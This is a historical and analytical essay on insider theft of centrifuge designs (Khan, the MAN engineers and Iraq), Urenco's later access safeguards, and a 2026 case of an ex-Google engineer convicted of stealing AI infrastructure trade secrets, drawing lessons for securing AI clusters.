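The working group had written a longer, secret report, which the Interior Ministry dates to 4 October 1979. The radio programme VPRO Argos later obtained a secret text on the affair and dates its copy to July, so that text was probably the groundwork for the October report. The version for parliament kept the cautious findings about Khan but did not mention the 4M. The British government had received the secret report in confidence in October, so it may well have known more than Dutch MPs about what the Netherlands had lost.

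They remained uninformed for almost 25 years. In 2004, after inspectors had found centrifuges of Urenco origin in Iran and Libya, the Dutch foreign minister, Ben Bot, wrote to parliament that there was still nothing to add to the 1980 report. *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005), a press release from the Dutch Campaign against Arms Trade, quotes him. It was issued in January 2005, on the day Argos broadcast its findings.

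Argos had only quoted from its copy. The government at first showed the main text only to the party leaders on parliament's intelligence committee. On 1 November 2005 Brinkhorst released it to everyone, with the names of people and companies blacked out. He called this an exceptional step, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2005). A number of appendices came out with it on 22 December, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*.

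Brinkhorst said the report was kept secret because it held a great deal of information about UCN's suppliers and important centrifuge parts, which together made a kind of shopping list for anyone who wanted to build a centrifuge. That is a fair point about the suppliers, given how much Khan had used them, but the government could have blacked out their names in 1980, as it did in 2005. The argument is weaker for the 4M. A government might not want to publicise which design Pakistan had seen, but this one could have told a few MPs in confidence.

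The full text gave MPs less than the row had led them to expect. Van Baalen, of the liberal VVD, said it had brought him no new insights. The annexes contained the firmer evidence on the 4M. The publication revealed more about the government, which had let parliament go on believing that Khan had seen only old designs.

Ministers disagreed about what Khan had taken. In 2004 Bot wrote that the finds in Iran and Libya strengthened the suspicion that Khan had stolen blueprints. Less than two years later Brinkhorst, a member of the same cabinet, told parliament that Khan had probably not taken any and that nothing since 1979 suggested otherwise. Brinkhorst thought Khan had mostly reconstructed the technology from what he had learned, because Khan had later written to ask for details. Those requests are decent evidence that Khan lacked a complete set of drawings, but he could still have had some.

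### The trial

The working group recommended involving the public prosecutor, and in February 1981 the justice ministry announced a criminal investigation of Khan. The authorities issued no arrest warrant, because Pakistan would not have extradited him. They also investigated FDO and another Dutch company, Van Doorne's Transmissie, and the courts acquitted both in the autumn of 1984.

On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. The charge covered only an attempt to obtain secret information, and it rested on two letters in which he had asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge components. Both letters were probably among those Veerman gave to the BVD.

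The prosecutors' choice is understandable. FDO had given Khan most of what he read, so theft would have been hard to prove, and the letters were much harder to explain away. But as a result, no court ever ruled on what he had done at FDO or Almelo.

In 1985 the appeal court overturned the conviction because it was unclear whether Khan had received the summons, which officials had sent to the wrong address. Donner stressed in 2006 that the appeal had left the substance of the judgment untouched. The prosecutors decided in June 1986 not to try Khan again because the events were too far in the past, he was in Pakistan, nobody knew his exact address, and a second trial in his absence could have failed again because of the summons. Donner called the decision "not entirely unwise".

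The Socialist MP Van Velzen pointed out that Khan had returned to the Netherlands since then. The government had banned him, but he kept visiting in secret and came at least three times with official permission, on humanitarian grounds. According to the Dutch Campaign against Arms Trade, the head of the BVD had approved at least one visit. In December 1988 the police arrested and expelled him. Extradition was therefore not the only way to bring him before a Dutch court, but by 1988 the prosecutors had already closed the case.

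The reasons for these decisions are now hard to check because the criminal file has disappeared. Two of the judges who had tried the case asked for it in early 2004, and the court's archive could not find it. Donner knew this by early 2005, but parliament did not hear of it until the autumn. He then had the archives inspectorate investigate. In *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (Rijksarchiefinspectie, 2005), the inspectors thought it likely that archivists had destroyed the file under the normal rules, but could not rule out that someone had borrowed it and never returned it. The archive had kept no record of destroying any file, so nobody could prove what had happened. The record of the hearing and the judgment of 1983 have survived.

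### Frits Veerman after the affair

On 7 October 1977, a few months after Veerman had shown FDO's management Khan's letter, the firm applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work. He lost his job on 1 July 1978.

Veerman complained to the National Ombudsman in 1983 that the BVD was behind his dismissal. In 1986 the Ombudsman cleared the service and found that the dismissal was not directly connected to the information Veerman had given it. In the 2006 debate Remkes told MPs that a court had looked into the matter and found no unfair treatment. Van Velzen replied that, according to Veerman, no court had ever heard his case. The Interior Ministry's later chronology supports Veerman's account, since it lists the Ombudsman's inquiry but no court ruling on the dismissal. Brinkhorst saw no reasonable interest in reopening the matter after thirty years.

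In July 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority did so anyway. The authority considered it plausible that FDO had dismissed Veerman because of his reports, and recognised him as a whistleblower. He died in February 2021, aged 76. That December the Interior Ministry concluded that it could not establish that the state had harmed him, so there was no legal ground for compensation. The ministry praised him for doing his civic duty and called it tragic that recognition had taken so long.

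The ministry had reason to doubt parts of Veerman's story, although it was judging its own security service and many of the records were gone. He said the BVD and the police had questioned him about thirty times, but the BVD's files show three conversations, and a police record from 1980 gives the number as three or four. His son said he could exaggerate. Veerman also claimed that officials had pressed him to keep silent when an investigating judge summoned him as a witness in 1983, and no record of that hearing survives.

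How Veerman's employer, FDO, treated him is easier to establish, and it also helps explain why the partners heard nothing. Veerman could not go to the Joint Committee himself, and any report he made had to pass through FDO and the Dutch authorities to reach London or Bonn. Anyone at FDO who knew his story would have hesitated to make a report of their own.

### Whether the CIA asked the Dutch to let Khan go

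In December 2004 the New York Times reported that the CIA had twice kept the Dutch from arresting Khan, once in the late 1970s and once in the 1980s, so it could keep watching Pakistan's programme. The Dutch government denied in February 2005 that the CIA had played any role. That August, Ruud Lubbers spoke to Argos. His word carried weight because he had been economics minister in the mid-1970s and became prime minister in 1982.

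Accounts of what Lubbers told the programme differ. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, he said that the CIA had pressed the Netherlands not to arrest Khan earlier and not to summon him again in 1985, because "the last word" in such matters always lay in Washington. In parliament, Van Baalen said Lubbers thought the CIA might have been involved. Another MP, Blom, understood from the press that Lubbers had heard nothing from the CIA and had taken this to mean that he need not have Khan prosecuted. Donner cited the verbatim transcript and said that Lubbers had only speculated that interference could have happened.

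Donner had an interest in playing the interview down, but he was citing a transcript. His other arguments were weaker. He said that Lubbers had been economics minister when Khan left, and that the intelligence services did not call on that kind of minister. But a security officer from that ministry had Khan taken off the centrifuge work. Donner also said that the prosecution was already under way by the time Lubbers became prime minister. That does not answer the claim about 1985, when Lubbers was prime minister and the Dutch had to decide whether to prosecute again.

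Lubbers also had a reason to blame American pressure rather than neglect by his own officials. He had been responsible for the ministry that knew of the suspicion in 1975 and did not tell the partners.

The documents do not settle whether the CIA interfered in the Khan case. Donner said that his ministry's files showed no sign of foreign interference, but he also said that the Dutch did not record such contacts, so the lack of a record proves little. Remkes told MPs that the security service knew of no CIA request to let Khan go. He conceded that the service had been in touch with foreign services about the affair, but would not say whether they included the CIA. Van Velzen said that former CIA employees contradicted the ministers, but he did not name any. A vice-president of the Amsterdam court suggested that the CIA might have been involved in the disappearance of the criminal file, but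 the archives inspectorate gave a simpler explanation.

The claim remains possible but unproven. The domestic reasons for not retrying Khan in 1986 are enough to explain that decision. The best circumstantial support for the claim is that the BVD chief approved one of Khan's visits. That would fit a service that preferred to watch him, but it would also fit the official humanitarian grounds. The claim also concerns only his arrest and trial. The CIA did not ask the Dutch to hide the leak from Britain and West Germany in any of these versions, and the Dutch could have reported it to the Joint Committee without arresting anyone.

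## Later leaks and later safeguards at Urenco

The Joint Committee was thinking of a foreign thief when it found its access rules adequate in 1979. Within ten years, three Germans who had worked on the centrifuge with official approval were helping Iraq to build one, and the rules about fourth-country nationals did not apply to them. The governments have since found a way to supply centrifuges to other companies and countries without showing them the design, but this protects the technology from customers better than from the people who develop it.

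### Three men from MAN

MAN New Technology, a company in Munich, developed and made centrifuges for the German side of the collaboration. Walter Busse, who had been in charge of manufacturing them, retired in the early or mid-1980s. He became a consultant, partly because his son was in danger of losing his house, a former colleague said. Bruno Stemmler, a physical chemist, joined MAN in 1969 and ran its first laboratory for testing how well the machines separated uranium. He lost that post in 1972 and stayed bitter about it. Karl Heinz Schaab, a laboratory technician, helped develop and assemble centrifuge parts from 1970 to 1982. Most of these details come from *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a case study on exportcontrols.info by American researchers who used trial evidence and interviewed Stemmler and several Iraqi scientists.

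All three had been given legitimate access. Schaab was authorized in 1972 to handle secret centrifuge information, and he could read everything on the subject in his department's safe. He also managed the department's classified files until 1980.

Iraq began its centrifuge programme in 1987 with an old American design that had never been classified, and made poor progress. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that Iraqi officials later admitted the country had formally decided in 1988 to build nuclear weapons. Iraq had also bought half of H+H Metalform, a German machine-maker whose co-owner, Dietrich Hinze, was keen to sell it more equipment.

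Busse telephoned Hinze in 1988 because he was advising a Brazilian naval establishment that was trying to make centrifuge parts on an H+H machine. Hinze put him on H+H's payroll and took him to Baghdad that spring, where the Iraqis showed them about 120 drawings. Busse recognised some of the parts. When the Iraqis asked who else could help, he recommended Stemmler, who was quarrelling with MAN over his pay and looking for other work.

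In August 1988 the three men met at Frankfurt airport. Stemmler had a blue cloth bag with a stack of centrifuge papers 20 to 30 centimetres thick, some with MAN's stamp on them. Hinze saw the papers, grew nervous and asked for a seat in another part of the plane. Over dinner in Baghdad he asked Stemmler whether this wasn't dangerous. Stemmler replied that the documents were his own know-how and he could do what he liked with it.

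The papers held classified designs for early centrifuges of the Urenco type, far better than anything Iraq had. Iraqi officials later said that the visit "provided a clear road" for their programme. Stemmler also explained the drawings and repaired a fault in an Iraqi test stand. The Iraqis often questioned him alone, since he might have said less in front of colleagues. That autumn he brought more papers to H+H, where an Iraqi trainee asked for a faster photocopier. Hinze refused, so Stemmler and the trainee drove two hours to the Iraqi embassy in Bonn and copied the papers there. In December Iraqi officials came to Stemmler's house near Munich to see more.

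Schaab joined in 1989, when he was running a small firm that still did some work for MAN. He said he had left MAN because his superiors had profited from his inventions and kept his name off valuable patents. Iraq gave his firm a contract worth about 500,000 marks for armour plating on cars. The contract also served as cover for later centrifuge orders.

Schaab described the deal for which he was later convicted in an account published by the Institute for Science and International Security. Stemmler had already given the Iraqis so many documents that he thought they would no longer pay him well for more, so he asked Schaab to offer them a set of drawings as if they were Schaab's. Stemmler put the papers in a locker at a Vienna railway station and gave Schaab the key. Schaab asked for 150,000 marks and settled for 100,000, of which Stemmler took only a fifth. Schaab said he had believed that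 Stemmler wanted a professorship in Baghdad and would use the drawings for teaching and research, and later admitted that he had been naive. He had also been afraid to carry the papers across the border himself, which is hard to reconcile with believing the sale was harmless.

### What MAN and the police knew

Some of MAN's staff knew by September 1988 that Stemmler and Busse were helping an Arab country with centrifuges, according to trial statements reported by exportcontrols.info. In January 1989 a supervisor told a man who had once worked for Busse to stop talking to Busse. The man, who had long seen Busse as a role model, phoned him to say he was disappointed and told him not to visit his workshop again.

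It is unclear whether any of these people went to the authorities. Schaab said that MAN did so after Stemmler asked one of its employees for help. In July 1989 the police picked up Stemmler, Busse and Hinze at their homes on suspicion of spying for Iraq, questioned them all day and released them without charge. Hinze thought the police mainly wanted to know whether the men had filed the right export applications.

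The police had questioned Schaab's partner, but the sale in Vienna still went ahead some months later, probably that autumn, by Schaab's account. A court eventually convicted Schaab for it. The treaty also required Bonn to tell its Urenco partners about suspected espionage, but it is unclear whether it did.

In Amsterdam, Frits Veerman had struggled to make his managers listen. At MAN, at least one supervisor already knew about Busse and told a subordinate to avoid him. The case study attributes the reluctance to report colleagues partly to German memories of Nazi and East German informers. That history may have contributed, but Veerman's anonymous telephone calls suggest that people also hesitate to report colleagues in countries without it.

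### From the inspections to a verdict

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 ended most of the German help. By October 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the economics ministry in Bonn had compiled a confidential report on German suppliers to Iraq's weapons programmes. The press had also named three small contractors that had allegedly delivered material suitable for centrifuges.

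International inspectors worked in Iraq from 1991 but took years to learn how much the three men had done. Stemmler had told the German authorities in 1990 about the test site he had visited, but he placed it in the wrong part of Baghdad because the Iraqis had driven him there by a roundabout route. After the war Iraq dismantled the test stands and filled the building with unrelated equipment. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the man in charge of the programme, defected. Iraq then revealed far more, including what Schaab and his colleagues had supplied. A senior Iraqi scientist said he had named Schaab because he thought Schaab was already in jail. Some Germans who knew the scientist suspected that he had acted on orders.

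Stemmler and Busse had died by then, and nobody ever charged them. Schaab had received a minor conviction in 1993 for exporting centrifuge parts without permission. German prosecutors reopened his case in late 1995, and he fled to Brazil in July 1996. Brazilian police arrested him that December, and he spent 15 months in jail before the country's Supreme Court ruled in his favour. He then returned voluntarily to Germany to plead guilty, on the advice of his lawyer, Michael Rietz, who expected a short sentence.

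The prosecutors charged Schaab with treason in February 1999. In June the court, with their agreement, narrowed the case to the documents he had sold. German law was aimed at spies with political motives, and Schaab had acted for money. Another difficulty was that almost all the drawings were unclassified or marked "official use only", the lowest German grade. The prosecutors persuaded the court that the set deserved the grade "confidential", because together the drawings revealed much more than any one of them did.

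The court sentenced Schaab to five years but released him the same day, because it counted each month in the harsh Brazilian jail as three and German courts customarily remit the last third of a sentence. He also had to pay 80,000 marks in fines and fees, the same amount as his share of the Vienna sale. exportcontrols.info mentions speculation that the authorities wanted to spare MAN and the government a long trial, which might have exposed weak security at the company. But the court also had ordinary reasons for leniency, since Schaab had confessed, surrendered voluntarily and helped to reconstruct what Iraq had received, and the judges accepted that the plan was Stemmler's.

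Most of the other suppliers fared better. Rietz, who also defended Hinze, said in a talk published by the Institute for Science and International Security as *German Companies' Deliveries to Areas of Tension* that the authorities had dropped most of the cases over exports to Iraq. Courts found H+H's managers guilty of illegal arms exports in 1994, but prosecutors brought no further charges when the firm's role in the centrifuge programme came out. Enforcement later improved, which PRIF, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, attributes to closer exchange of information between the authorities. It cites a company head who was sentenced to more than seven years in prison in 2005.

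The leak's importance is partly a guess, because the war stopped the programme before it had enriched a significant amount of uranium. The case study estimates that if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, by the mid-1990s it could have had centrifuge plants making enough material for several bombs a year. Stemmler doubted that Iraq could ever have run such a plant, but he had strong reason to play down his help. Inspectors believed that by early 1991 the Iraqi team was close to being able to build and run a centrifuge with confidence.

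### Approved access

The fourth-country rule was meant to catch people like Khan. These three were citizens of a partner state who needed the know-how for their work, so they would have had the same access even if everyone had applied the rule perfectly. Khan could have been denied access at the start, but MAN had to notice that employees it already trusted had changed.

Ordinary vetting might not have helped either. A background check looks for divided loyalties, and these men seem to have had none. According to exportcontrols.info, countries seeking nuclear weapons have tended to avoid ideologues because ideologues can be a security risk themselves. Busse, Stemmler and Schaab all needed money, for themselves or for their businesses, and two of them resented their old employer. MAN probably knew about the resentment, since it had removed Stemmler from his laboratory and must have heard his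 complaints about pay. It also put him in a separate building, where he became friends with Schaab.

MAN could have checked what papers an employee held whenever he lost a post or left in a dispute. This would have been a more modest precaution than treating every grievance about pay or patents as a warning sign, since such grievances are common among engineers and the firm would have suspected much of its staff. Schaab thought that Stemmler had access to every department at MAN, and Stemmler had built up a large private stock of papers. If the firm had asked him to return them in 1972, when he stopped running the laboratory, he would have had less to take to Baghdad.

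Schaab also said that firms registered papers marked "secret" or "confidential" but not those marked for official use only, so nobody would have noticed that these drawings were missing. He knew which papers went unregistered because he had kept his department's classified files for years. He claimed that he would never have sold anything with a higher classification.

MAN's documents also reached at least one other supplier. At the trial of Ernst Piffl, a German businessman whom the authorities had long suspected of illegal exports to Pakistan, a German expert testified that Piffl had classified centrifuge drawings with MAN's stamp on them (exportcontrols.info). The drawings may have come from the same three men or from somebody else, but either way MAN's control of its documents looks weak.

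### Selling the use of a machine without its design

A buyer who can take a machine apart can learn to copy it, as Iraq did with a centrifuge motor that Stemmler had brought out of MAN. Urenco's governments have addressed this danger by separating the use of centrifuges from the know-how behind them. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, the plants in Europe and the United States that use this technology are in principle "black boxes", whose operators feed in uranium and take out the enriched product without learning how the centrifuges are designed or made.

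The Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and manufactures the centrifuges, holds the know-how. Urenco owned the technology alone until 2006, when the Treaty of Cardiff took effect and brought in France. France's nuclear company Areva wanted to replace an ageing enrichment plant that used a different process, and it bought half of ETC. Urenco kept the other half. The two companies buy their centrifuges from ETC and compete with each other to sell enrichment. The European Commission insisted, on competition grounds, that they be barred from giving ETC's managers any commercial data, so the separation also keeps the two rivals from learning each other's business through ETC.

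The American arrangement is older. In the early 1990s Urenco joined several US utilities to form Louisiana Energy Services, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*. In July 1992 the three Urenco governments and the United States signed the Treaty of Washington, which allowed the technology into the US for this venture. By 2005 Urenco owned 70 per cent of the consortium, and the Sierra Club's *Dangerous Liaisons* noted that Urenco was the only partner with the classified information needed to build the plant. The plant opened in New Mexico in 2010. The Treaty of Paris of 2011 covers any further American plants that use ETC's machines. Areva planned one, but had not started building it by 2013.

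### Who may see what

Article VII of the Cardiff treaty, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007), obliges the governments to ensure that no shareholder gets access to classified information because of its holding. Areva's purchase of half of the company that makes its centrifuges therefore did not give it the right to see drawings of them.

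In practice the boxes are not completely closed. Hibbs and Rengifo describe a few "gray" areas, where ETC has shared limited classified information with regulators who must judge whether a plant is safe, and with the people who assemble centrifuges for installation there. In the United States, a small number of people at the NRC and at Urenco's American subsidiary have received some design information. The Paris treaty also assumes that staff from ETC, Urenco or Areva will be on site to give technical support. Servicing therefore has people who know the machines working alongside people who are not supposed to know them.

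To see information classified "confidential" or above, a person must have a clearance of that level from their own country and a need to know the information. The Cardiff annex also contains the nationality rule that was missing from the published text of the Treaty of Almelo. A person from outside the four countries may not see such information unless the Quadripartite Committee, the four governments' counterpart to the Joint Committee, has agreed.

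The duty to report suspected leaks also became wider. A national agency must now tell the committee and all the other agencies about a suspected leak, and later report what its investigation found and what it did to prevent another. An ETC security working group reports to the committee and regularly discusses information security with the company's managers. But each national agency still investigates cases on its own territory, so the other governments depend on it to be candid, as they did in 1975.

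Some of these rules would not have applied to the drawings Schaab sold, which were classified below "confidential" or not at all. The need-to-know and nationality provisions begin at "confidential", and the requirement to register papers and check them every year begins at "secret". The treaty still requires each state to protect papers with low classifications to an agreed minimum, but it has no rule for a collection of them that together reveals more than any single paper.

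The United States also restricts what Urenco can learn from the American plant. American law treats classified data produced there as an American secret, even when they come from a European machine. Under the Treaty of Washington, published in the Dutch Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland* (1992), Urenco may receive such data only if they are of a kind it already knows from its European plants. Urenco writes a guide to the results it expects, including the ways its machines fail. A classification specialist at the plant checks data against the guide before release, as far as practicable, and the NRC audits the released data. Anything new stays in the United States while the governments discuss it.

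The Paris treaty went further. According to the text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012), ETC could receive data new to Areva but could not show it to its French staff, and it had to withhold data new to Urenco from its British, Dutch and German staff. Engineers on the same ETC project might therefore have been allowed to see different results, depending on their nationality.

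### What the customer gives up

The customer depends on one supplier for machines it cannot examine, and must rely on that supplier when something goes wrong inside them. It also gives up most of its freedom to find an alternative. Urenco and Areva must offer any commercial centrifuge research project to ETC first, and may pursue it themselves only if ETC declines. A bill on the treaty in the French Assemblée nationale called this a right of first refusal. Even if ETC declines, the company must offer it the results before using them.

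In exchange, the treaty entitles both companies to as many centrifuges as they certify they need, and forbids ETC to favour one customer or plant over another within the four countries. A customer with no other supplier would probably not accept such dependence without these promises. Such promises are also easier to make when the customers own the supplier. A country that only bought machines, with no shares and no seat on the committee, would have less protection against delays or high prices.

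The screening rules can also hurt the supplier. If a machine in the United States behaves in a way that nobody in Europe has seen, the rules may keep that result from the people best able to explain it. The Paris treaty described such a case as a remote possibility. It is probably rare with a mature machine, but it could be much more common with a technology that changes every few months.

### Shareholders and governments

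In 2013, when Hibbs and Rengifo were writing, the British government and the German utilities wanted to sell their shares in Urenco, and the Dutch government had agreed to sell too. The worry was that a buyer from another country might get hold of Urenco's secrets. They thought this very unlikely, because the governments would still be responsible for the secrets. Shareholders had no seat on the Quadripartite Committee, and any change to the treaties needed every government's consent. One European expert told Hibbs and Rengifo that "the Netherlands would say no" if a new owner tried to bend a security decision.

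They did see some risk that private owners from outside the three countries would press for weaker oversight, and suggested a new agreement to spell out the governments' duties more fully. The Dutch wanted firmer guarantees, including the right to dismiss directors who exposed the company to proliferation risks and to strip shareholders of their votes. The other sellers and the potential buyers objected that nobody would want shares on those terms. The same groups of owners still hold the shares, so nobody has tested the argument.

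The argument is convincing about shareholders, since neither Khan nor the men from MAN got anything through ownership. But two of the three governments were sellers of shares as well as guardians of the secrets, and a buyer would pay more for a company with fewer restrictions. The argument also depends on governments protecting the secrets they are responsible for, and secrets leaked under the Dutch government in 1975 and under the German government in 1988.

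### The people who design the machines

Separating the use of centrifuges from knowledge of their design protects the design from the people who buy, run and own the plants, a large group that grows with every new site. It also means that far fewer people need to know the design, which makes those who do easier to watch. An AI cluster could do something similar by letting its partners use a model without holding the weights.

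Plant operators who never see a drawing can still learn which centrifuges break and how. The Paris treaty has a separate category for technology that belongs to the operators and comes from building and running the plants, and it treats failed centrifuges as a source of classified information.

Both of Urenco's known leaks came from development and manufacturing work. Even if the black boxes had existed in the 1970s and 1980s, FDO and MAN would still have had access to the designs. The Sierra Club article made a similar objection to the New Mexico plant, that someone could still steal the plans as Khan had done in Amsterdam.

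ETC's engineers are now in the position MAN's once held. The Cardiff treaty requires them to have a clearance, a need to know and, unless the committee agrees otherwise, the right nationality. Schaab met all three conditions while he worked at MAN. But the treaty has no rule about staff who have left, and Schaab sold the drawings seven years after leaving. Busse had already retired when he first flew to Baghdad.

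## The Google engineer convicted of taking AI trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had permission to read what he took, as Khan had at FDO and Schaab at MAN. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts, seven for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but in August the judge threw out the seven espionage counts.

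The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the fullest account of what Ding did. It is the prosecution's version, but the jury accepted it and the theft convictions still stand.

### Two jobs that Google did not know about

Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019. He worked on software that made graphics processors (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's data centres. His job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the whole system, from the hardware to the models it supported. He had agreed in writing not to keep copies of it when he left or take outside work related to Google's business.

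Ding began copying confidential documents to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued at intervals until 2 May 2023. Google monitored transfers out of its network, but his method of copying helped him avoid immediate notice. From mid-June 2022 he received emails from the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company that planned to make software to speed up AI work on GPUs. Rongshu had offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined meetings to raise money for the company.

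By the end of May 2023 he was running his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. It proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that distributes work among thousands of chips. In November he presented it to investors in Beijing at an event held by MiraclePlus, a programme for start-ups. He also sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding never told Google about either company.

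### What the files covered

The seven categories of trade secret covered the facility where Google trains its models: its own AI chips (TPUs), the machines built around TPUs and GPUs, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a network card that moves data quickly between machines. None of the charges concerned model weights. The owners of a shared AI cluster would have much the same material to protect, even if they never trained a valuable model.

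The number of files grew as the case went on, from more than 500 in the first charges to more than 1,000 in the 2025 indictment. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's later figure as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. At the trial, prosecutors relied on 105 of them as trade secrets. These are presumably the "more than two thousand pages" mentioned in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

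The two sides disagreed about how secret the documents were. Prosecutors said the documents would let Ding skip much of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. His lawyers said some of the information was already public in patents and Google's confidentiality labels made no sense. They also said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors had claimed in the indictment that only staff whose work related to the subject had access.

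The verdict does not settle that disagreement, because trade secret law requires only reasonable protection, and the jury could find that Google had provided it without deciding that few people had access. If the defence's figure is even roughly right, Google shared these documents far more widely than ETC shares its centrifuge designs.

### How Google found out

Google had many more ways to detect a leak than FDO did. It logged file transfers, compared where employees entered buildings with where they logged in, and restricted network access for staff travelling to China. None of these measures led anyone to Ding during the year he was uploading files.

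On 2 December 2023, while in China again, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator on 8 December that he had wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and deleted everything confidential. He did not mention the roughly 1,000 files already in the first account, and within about two weeks he had downloaded stolen files to his own computer. On 14 December he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

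Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at the investor event as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access, searched his network activity records and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. Bloomberg Government describes the colleague as one of Ding's former interns, who may have found it hard to refuse. Prosecutors gave no dates for scans during his long stay the previous winter, so it is unclear whether Google knew where he was then. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

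Google already had evidence of the earlier uploads in its logs on 8 December. It seems to have accepted a plausible explanation and a signature, and not to have checked further back for three weeks. FDO similarly moved Khan off the centrifuge project without finding out what he had already seen.

### Fourteen convictions, seven overturned

Under US law, theft of trade secrets means taking them for the benefit of anyone but their owner, knowing that this will harm the owner. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for one. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, and theft of trade secrets carries up to 10.

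In March 2024 a grand jury charged Ding with four counts of theft (Tweak.dk, *Tidligere Google-ingeniør tiltalt for tyveri af AI-hemmeligheder*). The February 2025 indictment charged him with seven counts of theft and seven of espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Ding objected that no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria replied that the law did not require government sponsorship (Courthouse News), but he also called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit China rather than himself (Law360, *USA v. Ding*). The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in three hours.

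The espionage counts then failed because prosecutors had charged Ding with copying he did between 2022 and spring 2023, but most of their evidence of a link to the Chinese state came from the following autumn and winter. That evidence included a presentation that cited China's AI policies, an application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, and a memo about selling to government agencies. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October.

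The prosecutors replied that Ding could have conceived the plan as early as May 2022, and that downloading the files in December 2023 was part of the same crime. The second argument was stronger, because by that December he had applied to the talent programme or was about to. But Chhabria did not think the prosecutors had presented the download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said they could have fixed this at the trial "with a few sentences".

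On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of espionage, ruling that the evidence did not show he had intended or known that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling does not settle what Ding wanted by the end of 2023.

On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to twelve months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the defence for three months' home confinement, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the sentencing guidelines suggested no more than six months, which the judge thought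 too little for such serious conduct.

He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Yet in his August ruling he had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He may have meant that Ding copied the files methodically but had little idea how to use them.

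Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions that bar Americans from buying significant shares or debt in Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates.

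MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to a statement reported in The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. According to the indictment, Ding had signed over 7 per cent of the company to a MiraclePlus affiliate in exchange for capital. Both accounts could be true if the money was never paid, but this is a guess.

### Ding and Khan

Khan and Ding both had authorised access, but Khan should not have had his, because nobody had asked the Joint Committee about his nationality. The safeguards that prosecutors described at Google include no nationality rule, so the question did not arise for Ding. He is closer to the men from MAN in this respect.

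Each man seems to have arrived with honest intentions and changed his mind two or three years later. Khan offered his help to Pakistan after India's nuclear test. Ding started copying in the same month that, according to Bloomberg Government, he began looking for jobs in China. A background check at hiring would probably have found nothing against either of them.

It is less clear that Ding had changed loyalties. Khan went to an embassy and then to a prime minister, while Ding went to investors and approached the Chinese state only later, when he needed customers and money. His motives look more like Schaab's. Regular questions about outside work might have helped, since he had two undeclared posts. But he signed a false statement in December 2023, so he might well have lied about those too.

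Detection was slow in both cases. Google took nineteen months from the first upload to find the thefts, and Britain and West Germany did not hear about Khan until 1979, although the Dutch had suspected him in 1975. Once Google knew, the FBI went to Ding's home within about a week, and the logs and his accounts showed which files he had copied. The Dutch working group could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken secret data. Logs did not prevent Ding's thefts, but they made it possible to establish afterwards what he had taken, at least for documents.

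Khan was in Pakistan, and his conviction was overturned on appeal. Ding was still in California when the FBI searched his home, but a day later he would probably have been out of reach as well.

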